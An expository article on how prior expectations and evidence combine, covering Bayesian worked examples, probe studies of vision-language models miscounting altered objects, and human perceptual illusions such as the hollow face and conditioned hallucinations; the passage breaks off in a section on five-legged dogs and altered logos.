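# When built-in human-like priors make an AI system confidently wrong about atypical cases

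## How prior expectations and evidence combine

A photograph, a medical scan or a few seconds of recorded speech is usually compatible with several states of the world. To choose among them, a person or machine relies on expectations about what is common, such as that hands have five fingers and hearts sit on the left. These expectations are right nearly all the time, and they make a good answer possible even when the information is poor. In atypical cases, however, they favor the wrong answer and can make a person or an AI system confidently wrong.

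The *prior* is what a system treats as likely before it looks at the case in hand. The *evidence* is the data from the case itself, such as pixels, sound, scanner readings or observed actions. Combining the two gives the *posterior*, the system's resulting belief. A *human-like prior* is one that people also hold, or one that a system learned from human data. An *atypical case* is a real case that departs from what the prior treats as normal. A *confident error* is a wrong answer that the system gives with high probability, or without expressing doubt when it could have.

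Vision scientists have long thought about seeing in this way. Any flat image on the retina could come from infinitely many solid objects, so the visual system has to infer the most likely one. Born and Bencomo (2021), in *Illusions, Delusions, and Your Backwards Bayesian Brain*, describe how it does this best by weighting each source of information according to its reliability. The prior can override the evidence entirely, as in the hollow-face illusion, where the inside of a mask looks like an ordinary face. *Predictive Processing in Sport and Exercise Science* gives the example of a tennis player who gets only a noisy glimpse of the ball and fills in the rest from expectation. The player's expectation is more precise against a longstanding training partner, so it gets more weight.

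### Bayes' rule and a hand with six fingers

Bayes' rule gives the exact arithmetic. Its simplest form uses odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of seeing this evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

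Suppose that one hand in 1,000 has six fingers. The prior odds that a hand in a photograph has six fingers are then 1 to 999. This round figure is realistic. *A review of polydactyly and its inheritance* (Bubshait, 2022) reports that polydactyly, the condition of having extra fingers or toes, occurs in 0.37 to 1.2 per 1,000 live births.

Now suppose the photograph is blurry and shows something like a sixth finger. Six-fingered hands produce such a blur 50 times as often as five-fingered hands do, since with five fingers it would have to be a shadow or part of another hand. The posterior odds of six fingers are then 50 to 999, a probability of about 5%. A sharp photograph might favour six by 100,000 to 1, which would raise the odds to about 100 to 1 and the probability to 99%. Even when the picture seems to show six fingers, following the prior and answering "five" is right unless the likelihood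 ratio exceeds 999.

Suppose the blur appears for every six-fingered hand and for one five-fingered hand in fifty. Among 100,000 hands, 100 have six fingers and all of them show the blur, but so do 1,998 of the five-fingered hands. A system that gives its most probable answer will call all 2,098 of these hands five-fingered with 95% confidence, and it will be right about 95% of them. Its *calibration*, the agreement between stated confidence and how often it is right, is therefore perfect. Yet it is wrong about every six-fingered hand, so its *bias rate*, the share of atypical cases that get the answer suited to a typical case, is 100%. Better pictures could reduce the total number of errors, but better use of the same blurry pictures could not. Because a system can have a good average score and good calibration and still fail on every atypical case, there is reason to measure those cases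 separately.

The right prior also depends on the population the person comes from. *Epidemiology of congenital polydactyly and syndactyly in Hunan Province, China* lists polydactyly rates of 0.32 per 1,000 births in southern Thailand and 2.34 per 1,000 in New York State. Given the same blurry photograph, the probability that the hand has six fingers is 1.6% with the Thai rate as the prior and 10.5% with the New York rate.

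### The same arithmetic for measurements

Fingers come in whole numbers. For quantities that vary smoothly, such as a length or the brightness of a spot on a scan, the standard textbook case describes both the prior and the noise in the evidence with a Gaussian, the familiar bell curve. Each curve has a centre and a spread (its standard deviation). Its *precision* is one divided by the spread squared, so a narrow curve has high precision. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) derives the rule for combining them. The precisions add, and the posterior mean is an average of the prior mean and the reading, weighted by precision:

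posterior precision = prior precision + evidence precision

posterior mean = (prior precision × prior mean + evidence precision × reading) ÷ posterior precision

Suppose the prior has mean 0 and spread 1, and an instrument with noise of spread 1 gives a reading of 6. Both precisions are 1, so the posterior mean is 3, halfway between the prior mean and the reading. The precisions add to 2, so the posterior spread is 1 ÷ √2, or about 0.71.

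The value 3 is three spreads from both the prior mean and the reading, so neither source gave it much support. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (2021) treats this as an undesirable compromise that agrees with neither source, and traces it to the thin tails of the bell curve. The formula for the posterior spread does not include the reading, so a surprising reading does not lower the stated confidence. The spread would still have been 0.71 if the reading had been 0, exactly matching the prior mean. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) notes this property in passing, and statisticians who study conflicts between priors and data regard it as a defect. *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement* (2016) calls the result "a false sense of certainty".

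If the true value is 6, it lies 3 ÷ 0.71, or about 4.2, standard deviations from the posterior mean. Under the system's posterior, an error at least that large should occur in about one in 45,000 cases.

The rule gives the best estimate, 3, if values in the world really follow a single bell curve around 0, because a reading of 6 is then nearly always a moderately high value plus a lot of noise. It goes wrong when the world also contains a small separate group whose true value is 6 and the prior omits it. Suppose one case in 1,000 belongs to such a group. A reading of 6 is about 11,500 times as probable for a member of the group as for everyone else. If the prior includes the group, Bayes' rule in odds form gives a 92% probability that the case belongs to it. The reading and the noise are the same as before, so the conclusion changes only because the prior now includes the rare group.

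These formulas also show *prior strength*, meaning how much contrary evidence it takes to move a system away from its prior. Eight independent readings averaging 6 would bring the posterior mean to 5.3. If the prior had a spread of 3 instead of 1, a single reading of 6 would bring it to 5.4. For proportions, the prior works like a set of earlier observations. Under the formula in *The Bayesian Way* (2025), a prior equivalent to 1,000 imaginary cases keeps 91% of the weight after 100 real ones.

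### Three failures behind one wrong answer

A system looks at a sharp photograph of a six-fingered hand and answers "five". At least three different faults could be responsible.

With an *overweighted prior*, the system detects the sixth finger but gives it too little weight. If it counts evidence at a third of its proper strength on a logarithmic scale, a likelihood ratio of 100,000 shrinks to about 46, and the probability it assigns to six fingers falls from 99% to about 4%. With *weak perception*, the system never extracts the sixth finger from the image. The photograph is sharp, but the information available for judgment is as vague as if it came from the blurry one, so falling back on the prior is reasonable. With an *excluded hypothesis*, six fingers is not among the answers the system can represent. This is equivalent to prior odds of zero, which remain zero when multiplied by any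 likelihood ratio.

The distinction between a strong preference and an exclusion applies throughout machine learning. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) separates soft inductive biases, which prefer some solutions but leave the others available, from restriction biases, which remove solutions. Enough evidence can overcome a soft bias but not a restriction bias.

One way to test whether a prior has excluded a hypothesis is to keep adding good evidence and see whether the answer ever moves. Researchers have run this test on systems that reconstruct an image from limited measurements, using an image generator as the prior. In *Reducing the Representation Error of GAN Image Priors Using the Deep Decoder* (2020), the prior was a generative adversarial network, which learns to imitate a collection of pictures. Its reconstructions improved with more measurements only up to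 a point, and some of the faces looked like the wrong person. *Invertible generative models for inverse problems* (2019) explains that a generator built to produce any image at all does not have this limit, and could in principle recover any picture from a full set of exact measurements. *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models* (2017) checks for the limit directly by searching the images the generator can make for the one closest to a real photograph. The remaining difference is the generator's representation error, which made up most of the total error in those experiments.

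The test can miss that the true hypothesis was excluded when a wrong one fits fairly well. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) describes this problem in robots that infer what a person wants from physical corrections. If a robot's set of possible goals omits the true one, the robot may treat the mismatch as slight noise. With more varied data, a single wrong goal is less likely to explain everything.

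Telling an overweighted prior from weak perception is harder, because better evidence helps in both cases. Examining the system's internal activity can help separate them. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, tested models that answer questions about images. They used pairs of pictures in which an edit changes the correct count, such as an ostrich with two legs and the same ostrich with three. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the count from the model's internal activity at each layer. Among the cases where the final answer followed the prior, a reliable probe gave the true count more than 50% probability at some intermediate layer in 49.8% of cases for a smaller model and 62.5% for a larger one. In those cases the model had extracted the evidence but didn't use it in its final answer. The remaining cases may be weak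 perception, though probes can miss information that is present.

A successful probe also doesn't prove that the model uses what the probe finds. To test this, Zhou and his coauthors ran the smaller model on the normal picture and replaced its internal state at a single layer with the state from the edited picture. Replacing the state at a middle layer hardly affected the answer, but doing so at a late layer pushed the answer towards the edited count, with the sharpest jump at layer 27 of 36. Probes could therefore read the true count at layers well before those where it had much influence on the answer.

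A model can fail to use visual evidence even when no prior about the object competes with it. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) ran similar probes on pictures of one to nine objects scattered on a white background, a scene with no typical count. Models still gave wrong counts when the right count could be read from their internal activity. Shifting one small model's internal activity towards the right count raised its accuracy on one set of images from about 27% to nearly 46%. To blame the prior, one therefore also has to show that the wrong answers match the typical value, in a task the system can otherwise do. For this reason, *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) pairs ordinary and altered pictures and keeps most of the counts small.

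Removing the evidence shows what the prior can do alone. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) tested a language model on visual questions without the images. The researchers had picked the questions to limit guessing from expectation. The model's accuracy was low, so the prior contributed little on those questions.

Researchers mostly have to infer people's priors from behaviour, and Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026) proved in *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception* that this can fail. If a person judges stimuli at a single low level of noise, several priors may fit the answers equally well, each paired with a different assumption about which errors the person tries hardest to avoid. Varying the noise, for instance by changing how long the stimulus is shown, usually identifies the prior. Measuring a machine's bias rate at only one quality of evidence leaves a similar ambiguity.

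### Where AI systems get human-like priors

Any finite set of examples fits endlessly many general rules, so every learning system needs prior expectations to choose among them. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) quotes Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" beyond strict agreement with the training examples. This is now called *inductive bias*, and it includes anything in a system's design or training that makes it favour some answers over others that fit the data equally well. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) summarises the no-free-lunch theorem, under which no learner does well on everything because an algorithm that generalises better on some kinds of data does worse on others. Designers therefore cannot remove bias, but they can change which bias a system has and how strong it is.

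People write some priors into a system by hand. A model of the human body may have a fixed set of limbs, and a model of pedestrians may assume that they take a direct route to a goal. Jaiswal and Srivastava (2024), in *Learning to Play Video Games with Intuitive Physics Priors*, built a game-playing program around expectations that developmental psychologists attribute to infants. The program identifies the object it controls by assuming that this object has a unique appearance, stays on the screen and moves when someone presses a key. On a version of Space Invaders, it reached the maximum score, while a standard deep-learning player trained on the same number of games reached about half. New colours and sizes did not affect the program's performance. But when the enemies started in partly random positions, its score fell to 42% of the maximum, compared with 28% for the deep-learning player.

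Architecture is a less visible source of prior expectations. Convolutional networks, long the standard design for image recognition, apply the same small filters across the whole image, so they treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears. This works as a belief about the world, though few engineers would describe it that way.

Training on human data can also give a model human-like priors. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, estimated the priors of OpenAI's GPT-4 by questioning it in a chain, with each answer supplying the data for the next question. Over many rounds, the starting data stop influencing the answers, which come to reflect the model's own prior. GPT-4's priors about causes, proportions and everyday quantities broadly resembled those found in people with the same method. Newer models also resemble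 people. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) compared models' judgments about causes with human ones, and found that having the models reason in writing first brought the less human-like among them closer to people, up to a rank correlation of about 0.85.

The source of a prior is a rough guide to how it will fail. A model designed with five finger slots cannot represent a sixth finger. A model trained on millions of photographs can usually represent six fingers, but few of its training examples show them, so it is more likely to fail by giving the prior too much weight. Learned generators can also exclude things, however. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a face generator whose training pictures underrepresent some people. When part of a photograph is missing, such a generator may fill the gap with plausible details that belong to someone else.

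### What priors are worth: an experiment with video games

The best argument for giving machines human-like priors is that people do so badly without them. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a small platform game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, fetches a key and takes it to a door. They then made versions whose appearance no longer gave useful hints, but kept the layout, the rewards and the shortest route to the door the same. They recruited 120 players online for each version, and nobody played twice. The players knew only that they should use the arrow keys to finish as fast as they could.

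| What the redrawing did | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original game) | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Turned objects into plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Filled empty space with textures like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Swapped meanings (monster and spikes drawn as treats, ladders as fire) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Gave every platform and ladder a different look | 7.6 | 14.8 |
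| Hid the objects among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Removed all of these cues together | 20 | 40 |

Without any object cues, the game took about eleven times as long, and players wandered almost at random. Many gave up, even after the researchers more than doubled the pay, so the average of 20 minutes may understate how long a typical player would need. General expectations mattered most: players slowed down more when they couldn't rely on distinct things being worth investigating, or on things that look alike behaving alike, than when they couldn't use their knowledge of what a key is for.

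The version with swapped meanings is the most relevant to atypical cases. Its players needed 6.1 minutes, compared with 4.3 for those who saw plain blocks, so players were slower with a misleading prior than with none.

Dubey and colleagues used a reinforcement-learning program to check whether the redrawn games were simply harder to look at. Such a program learns by trial and error, and this one started with no knowledge of keys or monsters. It played simplified versions of the game because the full one was too hard for it. Hiding the meanings, the objects or the walkable surfaces made no significant difference to its performance. Only removing visual similarity did, nearly doubling the number of actions the program needed. The researchers attributed this to its convolutional network, which has a similarity prior built in.

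Language models now bring strong expectations from arcade and video games to unfamiliar games, so the 2018 contrast between people with priors and machines without them no longer holds. The benchmark that *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes puts a player into an unfamiliar game with no instructions and counts the actions needed to solve it on first contact. *Schema* (2026) reports that an agent running on Anthropic's model Fable 5 finished all 25 public games, using 57% of the actions that first-time human players took. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) credits the models' expectations with making it possible to solve such games within a few hundred actions, but also reports that when the expectations mislead, each further action reinforces the wrong reading of the game.

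Prior expectations can mislead people too. Dubey and colleagues made a game with a robot, a princess and rewards hidden in the empty space around them. The 30 people who played it assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

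## When expectation overrides the senses in human perception

The players who went straight to the princess could have decided to explore instead. People have much less control over the priors that shape perception. They can keep seeing something they know is false, even with the evidence against it in front of them.

### The hollow face

A person who looks into the back of a mask usually sees a normal face with its nose pointing outwards. Binocular disparity, the small difference between the images in the two eyes, indicates that the nose is farther away than the cheeks, and so does the way the eyes focus at close range. Shading is ambiguous, because a hollow lit from below looks much like a bump lit from above. But the eyes, nose and mouth are in the right places for a face, and the faces people meet in daily life are convex. That prior makes a convex face the most probable interpretation,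 so the viewer sees one.

Grosjean, Rinkenauer and Jainta (2012), in *Where Do the Eyes Really Go in the Hollow-Face Illusion?*, showed 23 young adults a virtual mask through 3D glasses and asked whether its nose pointed towards them or away. Twelve answered "towards" on most trials with the hollow mask as well as with the normal one, so the prior does not override the senses in everyone. The nine of these twelve with good enough eye recordings answered "towards" on 95.1% of trials with the normal mask and 94.4% with the hollow one. Turning the hollow mask 35 degrees to the side cut the figure to about 30%.

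The eye recordings show that disparity still influenced the eye muscles, although it did not change what people saw. The eyes turn inwards to look at something near. When people saw the hollow nose as pointing at them, their eyes turned inwards too, but somewhat late and only about half as far as for a nose that really pointed at them. Grosjean and colleagues also describe an experiment by Króliczak and coworkers, who asked people to flick a small object off the cheek or forehead of a hollow face. The participants saw the illusion, yet their fast flicks were accurate. In another team's experiment, slower pointing movements followed the illusion. These results fit an overweighted prior better than weak perception, since the brain has the contrary evidence and uses it for some purposes.

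Better evidence can eventually override the expectation. The disparity that a given depth produces shrinks roughly with the square of the viewing distance, so it becomes much larger as the viewer approaches. Rogers and Hughes (2023), in *The turn of the dice*, asked several dozen volunteers at a conference to walk towards a pair of hollow dice, an artwork by Hughes, from three or four metres away. All of them saw ordinary solid dice at first. With both eyes open, they typically saw the dice become hollow at 100 to 150 centimetres. With one eye closed, most had to come within 50 centimetres. With hollow faces, the illusion persisted at even closer distances. It grew stronger when Koessler and Hill (2015), in *Pinhole Viewing Strengthens the Hollow-Face Illusion*, had people look through a pinhole, which removes most of the information from focusing. The visual system therefore treats a hollow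 face as improbable but not impossible.

When a viewer who sees a hollow face as convex walks sideways past it, the face also appears to turn. Walking shifts the near and far parts of an object relative to each other, which should also help the viewer judge depth. But Rogers and Hughes work out that the shifts from a stationary hollow face are the same as those from a convex face that turns to follow the viewer, through twice the angle the viewer has moved around it. Viewers see this rotation, and many find the depth more vivid than before. Once the prior has determined the perceived depth, the visual system interprets evidence that could have corrected the mistake as a rotation that isn't happening.

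Researchers disagree about which prior is responsible. The psychologist Richard Gregory attributed the illusion to a lifetime of seeing convex faces, and an upright hollow face fools people more often than an upside-down one. Others point out that most hollow moulds look convex, whatever the object, and propose a general preference for convex shapes, which the dice support. The two explanations are compatible, and the difference between upright and upside-down faces suggests that knowledge of faces adds to the general preference.

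Neither explanation includes what the viewer knows about this particular mask. If that knowledge entered the calculation as a prior, it would reverse the odds, and anyone who had handled the mask would see it as hollow. The illusion persists, so the visual system must be relying on a prior that conscious knowledge barely affects. This is also the best reason for calling the prior overweighted, since "convex" is a sensible guess for a stranger who glimpses the mask across a room but not for someone who has just turned it over in their hands.

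### Light from above, and retraining by touch

Experience can change a perceptual prior even when knowledge cannot. The clearest experiments concern the assumption that light comes from above. A flat disc that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom looks like a bump, and the same disc upside down looks like a dent. Either disc could be a bump or a dent depending on where the light comes from, so people must be assuming a direction. *Bayesian cognitive science, predictive brains, and the nativism debate* describes that direction more precisely as above and to the left. It also separates the question of whether people are born with this prior from the question of whether it can change, which researchers often confuse.

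Adams, Kerrigan and Graf (2010), in *Efficient Visual Recalibration from Either Visual or Haptic Feedback*, tested whether the direction people assume light comes from can change. They first measured each person's assumed direction from judgments of shaded discs at 24 orientations. People then felt the discs with a fingertip attached to a force-feedback device. The felt shapes matched light from 30 degrees to one side of each person's assumed direction, so some discs that looked like bumps felt like dents. The 11 people who trained this way while viewing the discs with one eye spent three hours alternating between training and tests without touch. Their judgments in the tests shifted towards the trained direction, and the shift grew on a second day. Among those the researchers followed up, it persisted over the next week despite ordinary life under overhead light.

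Another 11 people learned less despite having more information. They trained with both eyes open and with an added line across each disc, so disparity showed them the true shape from the start, and their prior did not measurably move on the first day. A further 10 people got disparity without touch, and only intermittently, after they had already formed an impression of the shape. They learned as much as the people who had trained by touch with one eye. Adams and her coauthors conclude that a prior moves when someone first sees something incorrectly and then has to revise that perception, which they call the "oops" factor. The 11 people who saw the true shape from the start had little reason to change their prior.

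Such retraining has limits. In *Modification of the convexity prior but not the light-from-above prior*, training by sight and touch weakened the preference for convex shapes even in rapid visual search, but changed the light prior only when people judged shapes deliberately. *Visual Effects of Haptic Feedback Are Large but Local* reports that the effects of touch faded quickly and stayed near the place people had touched, and questions whether any underlying assumption had changed. Adams and colleagues suspect that their participants learned a second light prior for the laboratory and kept the old one for everywhere else. That would explain why a week of daylight did not undo the training, but it would also mean that the correction applies only in the setting where people learned it.

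### Why faint things seem slow

The slow-motion prior is the example best worked out mathematically. In *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002) built a model of motion perception that assumes the eye's local measurements of motion are noisy and that slow motion is more common than fast. *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)* describes the prior as a bell curve centred on zero speed.

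The model predicts that an object with little contrast against its background will look slower than it is. Lower contrast makes the measurement noisier, so the precision-weighted average moves towards the prior. Suppose the prior is centred on zero with a spread of 5 degrees of visual angle per second, and a striped pattern drifts at 10. If the measurement noise has a spread of 1 at high contrast and 5 at low contrast, the estimated speed drops from 9.6 to 5. Most experiments find an effect in this direction.

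The same two assumptions also explain some errors about direction. When people see a moving edge through a small opening, they can detect only the part of its motion at right angles to the edge, so many combinations of speed and direction fit what the eye receives. When a narrow, faint rhombus moves to the right, people see it drift diagonally downwards. The diagonal motion is slower than the true one, so the prior favours it, and the evidence is too weak to override the prior. At high contrast, people correctly see the rhombus move to the right. According to *Learning what to expect*, the model also estimated natural motion more accurately on average than one without the prior. The illusions come with that gain in accuracy, as the misjudged six-fingered hands did in the earlier example.

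In *Contrast dependency and prior expectations in human speed perception*, Sotiropoulos, Seitz and Seriès (2014) had six people compare the speeds of drifting stripes over five days. Lower contrast made the stripes look slower in nearly every condition. This effect was weaker for fast motion than for slow at contrasts between 3% and 15%, but stronger for fast motion between 15% and 95%. A single prior cannot produce that reversal, and the standard model did not reproduce it, although it accounted for 78% of the variance overall. The researchers also showed fast stripes four times as often as slow ones to see whether the prior would shift, as it had in their earlier work, but found no consistent change.

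### Training people to hear a tone that isn't there

The priors described so far took years to form, but Powers, Mathys and Corlett (2017) created one in a single experiment, reported in *Pavlovian conditioning-induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors*. Participants listened for a faint 1,000-hertz tone in white noise while a checkerboard appeared on a screen. The researchers found the loudness at which each person could just detect the tone, then ran 12 blocks of 30 trials. In the early blocks, the checkerboard often came with a tone at that loudness, so people learned to expect it. In later blocks, the tone was more and more often quieter or missing. If someone reported a tone when only the checkerboard had appeared, the researchers counted it as a conditioned hallucination.

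The 59 participants belonged to four groups. Fifteen had a psychotic illness and heard voices, 14 had a similar illness without voices, 15 heard voices every day but had no diagnosis, and 15 had neither. All four groups reported some tones that were not there. Those who heard voices, with or without a diagnosis, reported more of them (p < 0.0001) and indicated more confidence by holding the response button down longer. The groups differed only when the tone was absent or so quiet that people would detect it a quarter of the time, which would fit a difference in how they used the prior when the evidence was poor.

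To measure how much people rely on expectation, Powers and colleagues fitted a model of a learner with beliefs about whether a tone is present on this trial, how reliably tones come with checkerboards, and how fast that link is changing. A separate number, the prior weight, sets how much expectation counts relative to what the person hears. At a weight of 1 they count equally, and above 1 expectation counts for more. Suppose someone expects a tone with 80% probability but hears no sign of one. If the weight works as a simple ratio, a person with a weight of 1 ends up 40% confident that there was a tone and answers "no", while a person with a weight of 3 ends up 60% confident and answers "yes".

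The fitted weight was higher in people who heard voices, again regardless of diagnosis (p < 0.001). The part of the model that turns beliefs into button presses did not differ between groups. People with a psychotic illness, whether or not they heard voices, were slower to recognise that the link between checkerboard and tone was breaking down. The fitted weight depends on the model, though, and a different model could attribute the same answers to expectation and hearing in different proportions.

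It is also possible that people said "yes" without hearing anything. Fry, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations*, review a century of such experiments. Results ranged from no effect to at least one false perception in 95% of participants. One early experimenter told participants that their jobs depended on doing well, and found more false perceptions than a colleague had without the threat. Fry and colleagues note that the threat may have changed only what people were willing to report. Brain scans by Powers and his coauthors provide some evidence that people did perceive the absent tone. Areas of auditory cortex that respond to the tone were more active when people reported an absent tone than when they correctly reported silence.

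*Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability* (Buck, Iigaya and Horga, 2025) gives the example of a traveller in a noisy subway station who thinks someone has called their name. The traveller may expect to hear it, or may want to have heard it. Either makes the traveller more likely to report hearing it, but in the paper's model only the expectation changes what the traveller perceives. The paper therefore treats confident false reports as a better sign of hallucination than false reports in general.

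### Strong or weak priors in psychosis

Drawing on these experiments, Corlett, Horga and colleagues (2018) proposed a general account in *Hallucinations and Strong Priors*, in which people hallucinate when their expectations are too precise and override sensory input. Evidence from healthy people is consistent with this account. In *Overly Strong Priors for Socially Meaningful Visual Signals*, those more prone to hallucinations were also quicker to see faces in noisy images.

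An older account, detailed in *The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis* (Sterzer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), holds nearly the opposite. It proposes that when expectations are too imprecise, ordinary sensations keep surprising the person, who forms delusions to explain them. The brain normally predicts and dampens the sensory effects of a person's own actions. When that prediction fails, people may feel that someone else is causing their movements, or hear their inner speech as another person's voice. The account also implies that people with psychosis should be harder to fool with illusions that depend on priors. Born and Bencomo cite evidence that patients with schizophrenia are less susceptible to the hollow-face illusion.

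The evidence from illusions is less consistent than that example suggests. *A review of abnormalities in the perception of visual illusions in schizophrenia* reports that most studies find people with schizophrenia less susceptible to illusions, but results vary even for the same illusion. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, where a circle looks smaller when larger circles surround it, one study found that only patients with disorganised symptoms were less susceptible, and another found no difference between patients and healthy people. *Systematic review of visual illusions in schizophrenia*, which covers 45 studies, notes that conflicting results have led some researchers to doubt that patients see illusions abnormally at all.

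Dopamine, which most antipsychotic drugs block, has opposite effects in the two accounts. Born and Bencomo propose, in a hypothesis they call highly speculative, that it reduces the influence of expectations on certain cells in the cortex and so favours the senses. Sterzer and colleagues describe an experiment in which amphetamine made people rely more on expectations when judging sounds, and the size of this bias correlated with dopamine release in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. Both proposals could be right, since they concern different parts of the brain.

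The most common way to reconcile the two sides is to propose that the strength of priors varies across stages of perception. These stages run from simple features such as edges and tones up to objects, words and meanings, and each has its own expectations. A person could have imprecise expectations about simple sounds, which let noise through, and a strong expectation of speech, which makes them hear that noise as a voice. Similarly, a person could have a strong prior that a face is present but a weak prior that faces are convex. *Computational Mechanism for the Effect of Psychosis Community Treatment* adds that the balance may change over the course of an illness.

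This is plausible, but the data don't divide neatly into weak low-level and strong high-level priors. So far they divide most clearly by symptom. Sterzer and colleagues describe a study in which healthy people used prior knowledge of either the overall scene or its details to make out ambiguous images. People prone to hallucinations relied more on both kinds of knowledge, while those prone to delusions relied less on knowledge of details. In the tone experiment too, giving priors more weight was associated with hearing voices, while slow learning about change was associated with psychotic illness.

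Recent experiments mostly support strong priors in hallucination, though they disagree about which prior is strong. *Empirically Integrating the Evidence for Different Predictive Coding Components* (2025) combined a conditioned-hallucination task with recordings of the brain's electrical activity. People who often perceived an absent stimulus trusted their internal model more, while those who seldom did trusted their senses more. People who hallucinated more in the laboratory also reported more such experiences in daily life, but this link disappeared once the researchers adjusted for hearing threshold. In 2026, *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech* extended the strong-prior finding to speech. It also describes conflicting earlier results. In some studies, hallucination-prone people gave extra weight to expectations the experimenter had just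 taught them. In others, they had a general expectation of hearing speech in noise but used the taught expectations no more than anyone else.

An account that lets any prior be strong or weak at any stage can fit almost every result, and Sterzer and colleagues warn that a theory that explains everything is of little use. Buck and colleagues find that researchers rarely test strong priors against rival explanations in the same experiment. Researchers test strong priors with tasks about sensory expectation, but they usually use tasks about reward to test the main rival, which holds that hallucinations arise because irrelevant events seem important. A success for either theory is therefore little evidence for or against the other.

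### The size-weight illusion and the choice of priors

Bayesian models of perception in general face a similar complaint, that a model can fit anything if the modeller can choose the prior after seeing the result. In the size-weight illusion, for example, people lift a large and a small object of equal weight, and the small one feels heavier. They expect the large one to be heavier, so a simple average of prior and evidence should make it feel heavier. *“Impossible” Somatosensation and the (Ir)rationality of Perception* describes this as perception moving away from the prior, when it normally moves towards it. The illusion survives when people know that the weights are equal. According to *The size-weight illusion and beyond*, it also survives after their grip has adapted to the true weights, so the hand can act on correct information that does not change what the person feels, as happened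 with the flicking movements and the hollow face.

Two explanations fit the size-weight illusion, in which the smaller of two equally heavy objects feels heavier, into a Bayesian model. Peters, Ma and Shams (2016), in *The Size-Weight Illusion is not anti-Bayesian after all*, propose that people also infer density. Equal weights in unequal sizes suggest that the smaller object is denser, and the final estimate of weight takes this into account. Bays (2024), in *Weight illusions explained by efficient coding based on correlated natural statistics*, argues that because the nervous system has limited capacity, it should represent common combinations of size and weight more finely than rare ones. An unusual object is then easier to confuse with even more unusual ones than with ordinary ones, so the best estimate can move away from what is typical. A simpler explanation, which *Size, weight, and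 expectations* calls the most common one, does not use Bayes' rule. It holds that people judge weight relative to what they expected, so an object that is heavier than it looked feels heavy.

A critic could fairly say that the original prediction failed and that theorists then added assumptions until the model fitted. The best reply is to test those assumptions separately. Bays did so by measuring how precisely people judge weight across objects of different mass and volume. People's precision matched the estimated distribution of those properties among everyday objects, which does not depend on the illusion. *Mass Is All That Matters in the Size–Weight Illusion* describes another check, in which people spent several days lifting objects made so that the smaller ones were heavier. The illusion shrank and finally reversed, which supports a learned expectation of some kind about size and weight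 but does not decide between the Bayesian explanations and the simpler one.

Modellers can also leave the prior unchanged when a model fails. When the slow-motion model failed to predict the effect of contrast at different speeds, Sotiropoulos and colleagues could have assumed that people have one speed prior for faint stripes and another for clear ones. They rejected this because neither theory nor data justified it, and instead combined the model with a rival account of how the eye's measurements depend on speed and contrast. This improved the fit, but it was also an adjustment after the fact and needs its own test. A more general safeguard is to vary the noise within an experiment, which Hahn and his coauthors proved usually leaves only one prior that fits.

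### From human illusions to machines

When a machine makes the same mistake as a person, the cause has to be found by examining the machine. MotionNet, the neural network in *But Still It Moves*, also misjudges the narrow rhombus, estimating its motion correctly at high contrast but as diagonal at low contrast. Weiss and his coauthors explained the human error with an explicit preference for slow speeds. MotionNet's error comes from a shift in activity among its units. Units tuned to fast motion indicate the correct direction, while units tuned to slow motion indicate the diagonal and become more active at low contrast. The resulting estimates resemble the effect of a slow-motion prior. A shared illusion is therefore a good reason to test a machine for an overweighted prior, but it does not establish that the machine has one or how it would respond to retraining.

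The human experiments suggest checking whether information missing from an AI system's answer still affects something else the system does, as disparity still affected the viewers' eye movements. The numbers measured in people, such as the fitted prior weights or the distance at which the dice start to look hollow, have no direct counterpart in a machine. A viewer who doubts the mask can also walk up to it until it looks hollow, but many AI systems must answer from a single photograph or scan and cannot collect more evidence.

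## Image-and-language models shown animals with extra or missing parts

A vision-language model answers written questions about pictures. It usually combines an image encoder, which turns the picture into numbers, with a language model that has learned from a vast amount of text that dogs have four legs. A sharp picture of a five-legged dog is therefore clear evidence that conflicts with a strong prior.

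### Five-legged dogs and four-striped logos

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add one leg to each of 91 kinds of animal, producing 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. People discarded pictures in which the extra leg was unclear. The researchers also gave an Adidas-like logo four stripes instead of three, added or removed a star or stripe on flags, removed or swapped a piece in chess positions, and added or removed a row or column on game boards. They asked neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

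The researchers tested five leading models of the time: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their accuracy averaged 17% and their bias rate was 76%. On the altered animals, accuracy averaged 2%, and only GPT-4.1 got above 1%. When asked yes-or-no questions about the altered pictures, such as whether a five-legged animal had four legs, the models were right 25% of the time, well below the 50% expected from random guessing.

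The image generators had similar trouble. When the researchers asked for an Audi with five rings on its badge, Google's generator often drew the usual four.

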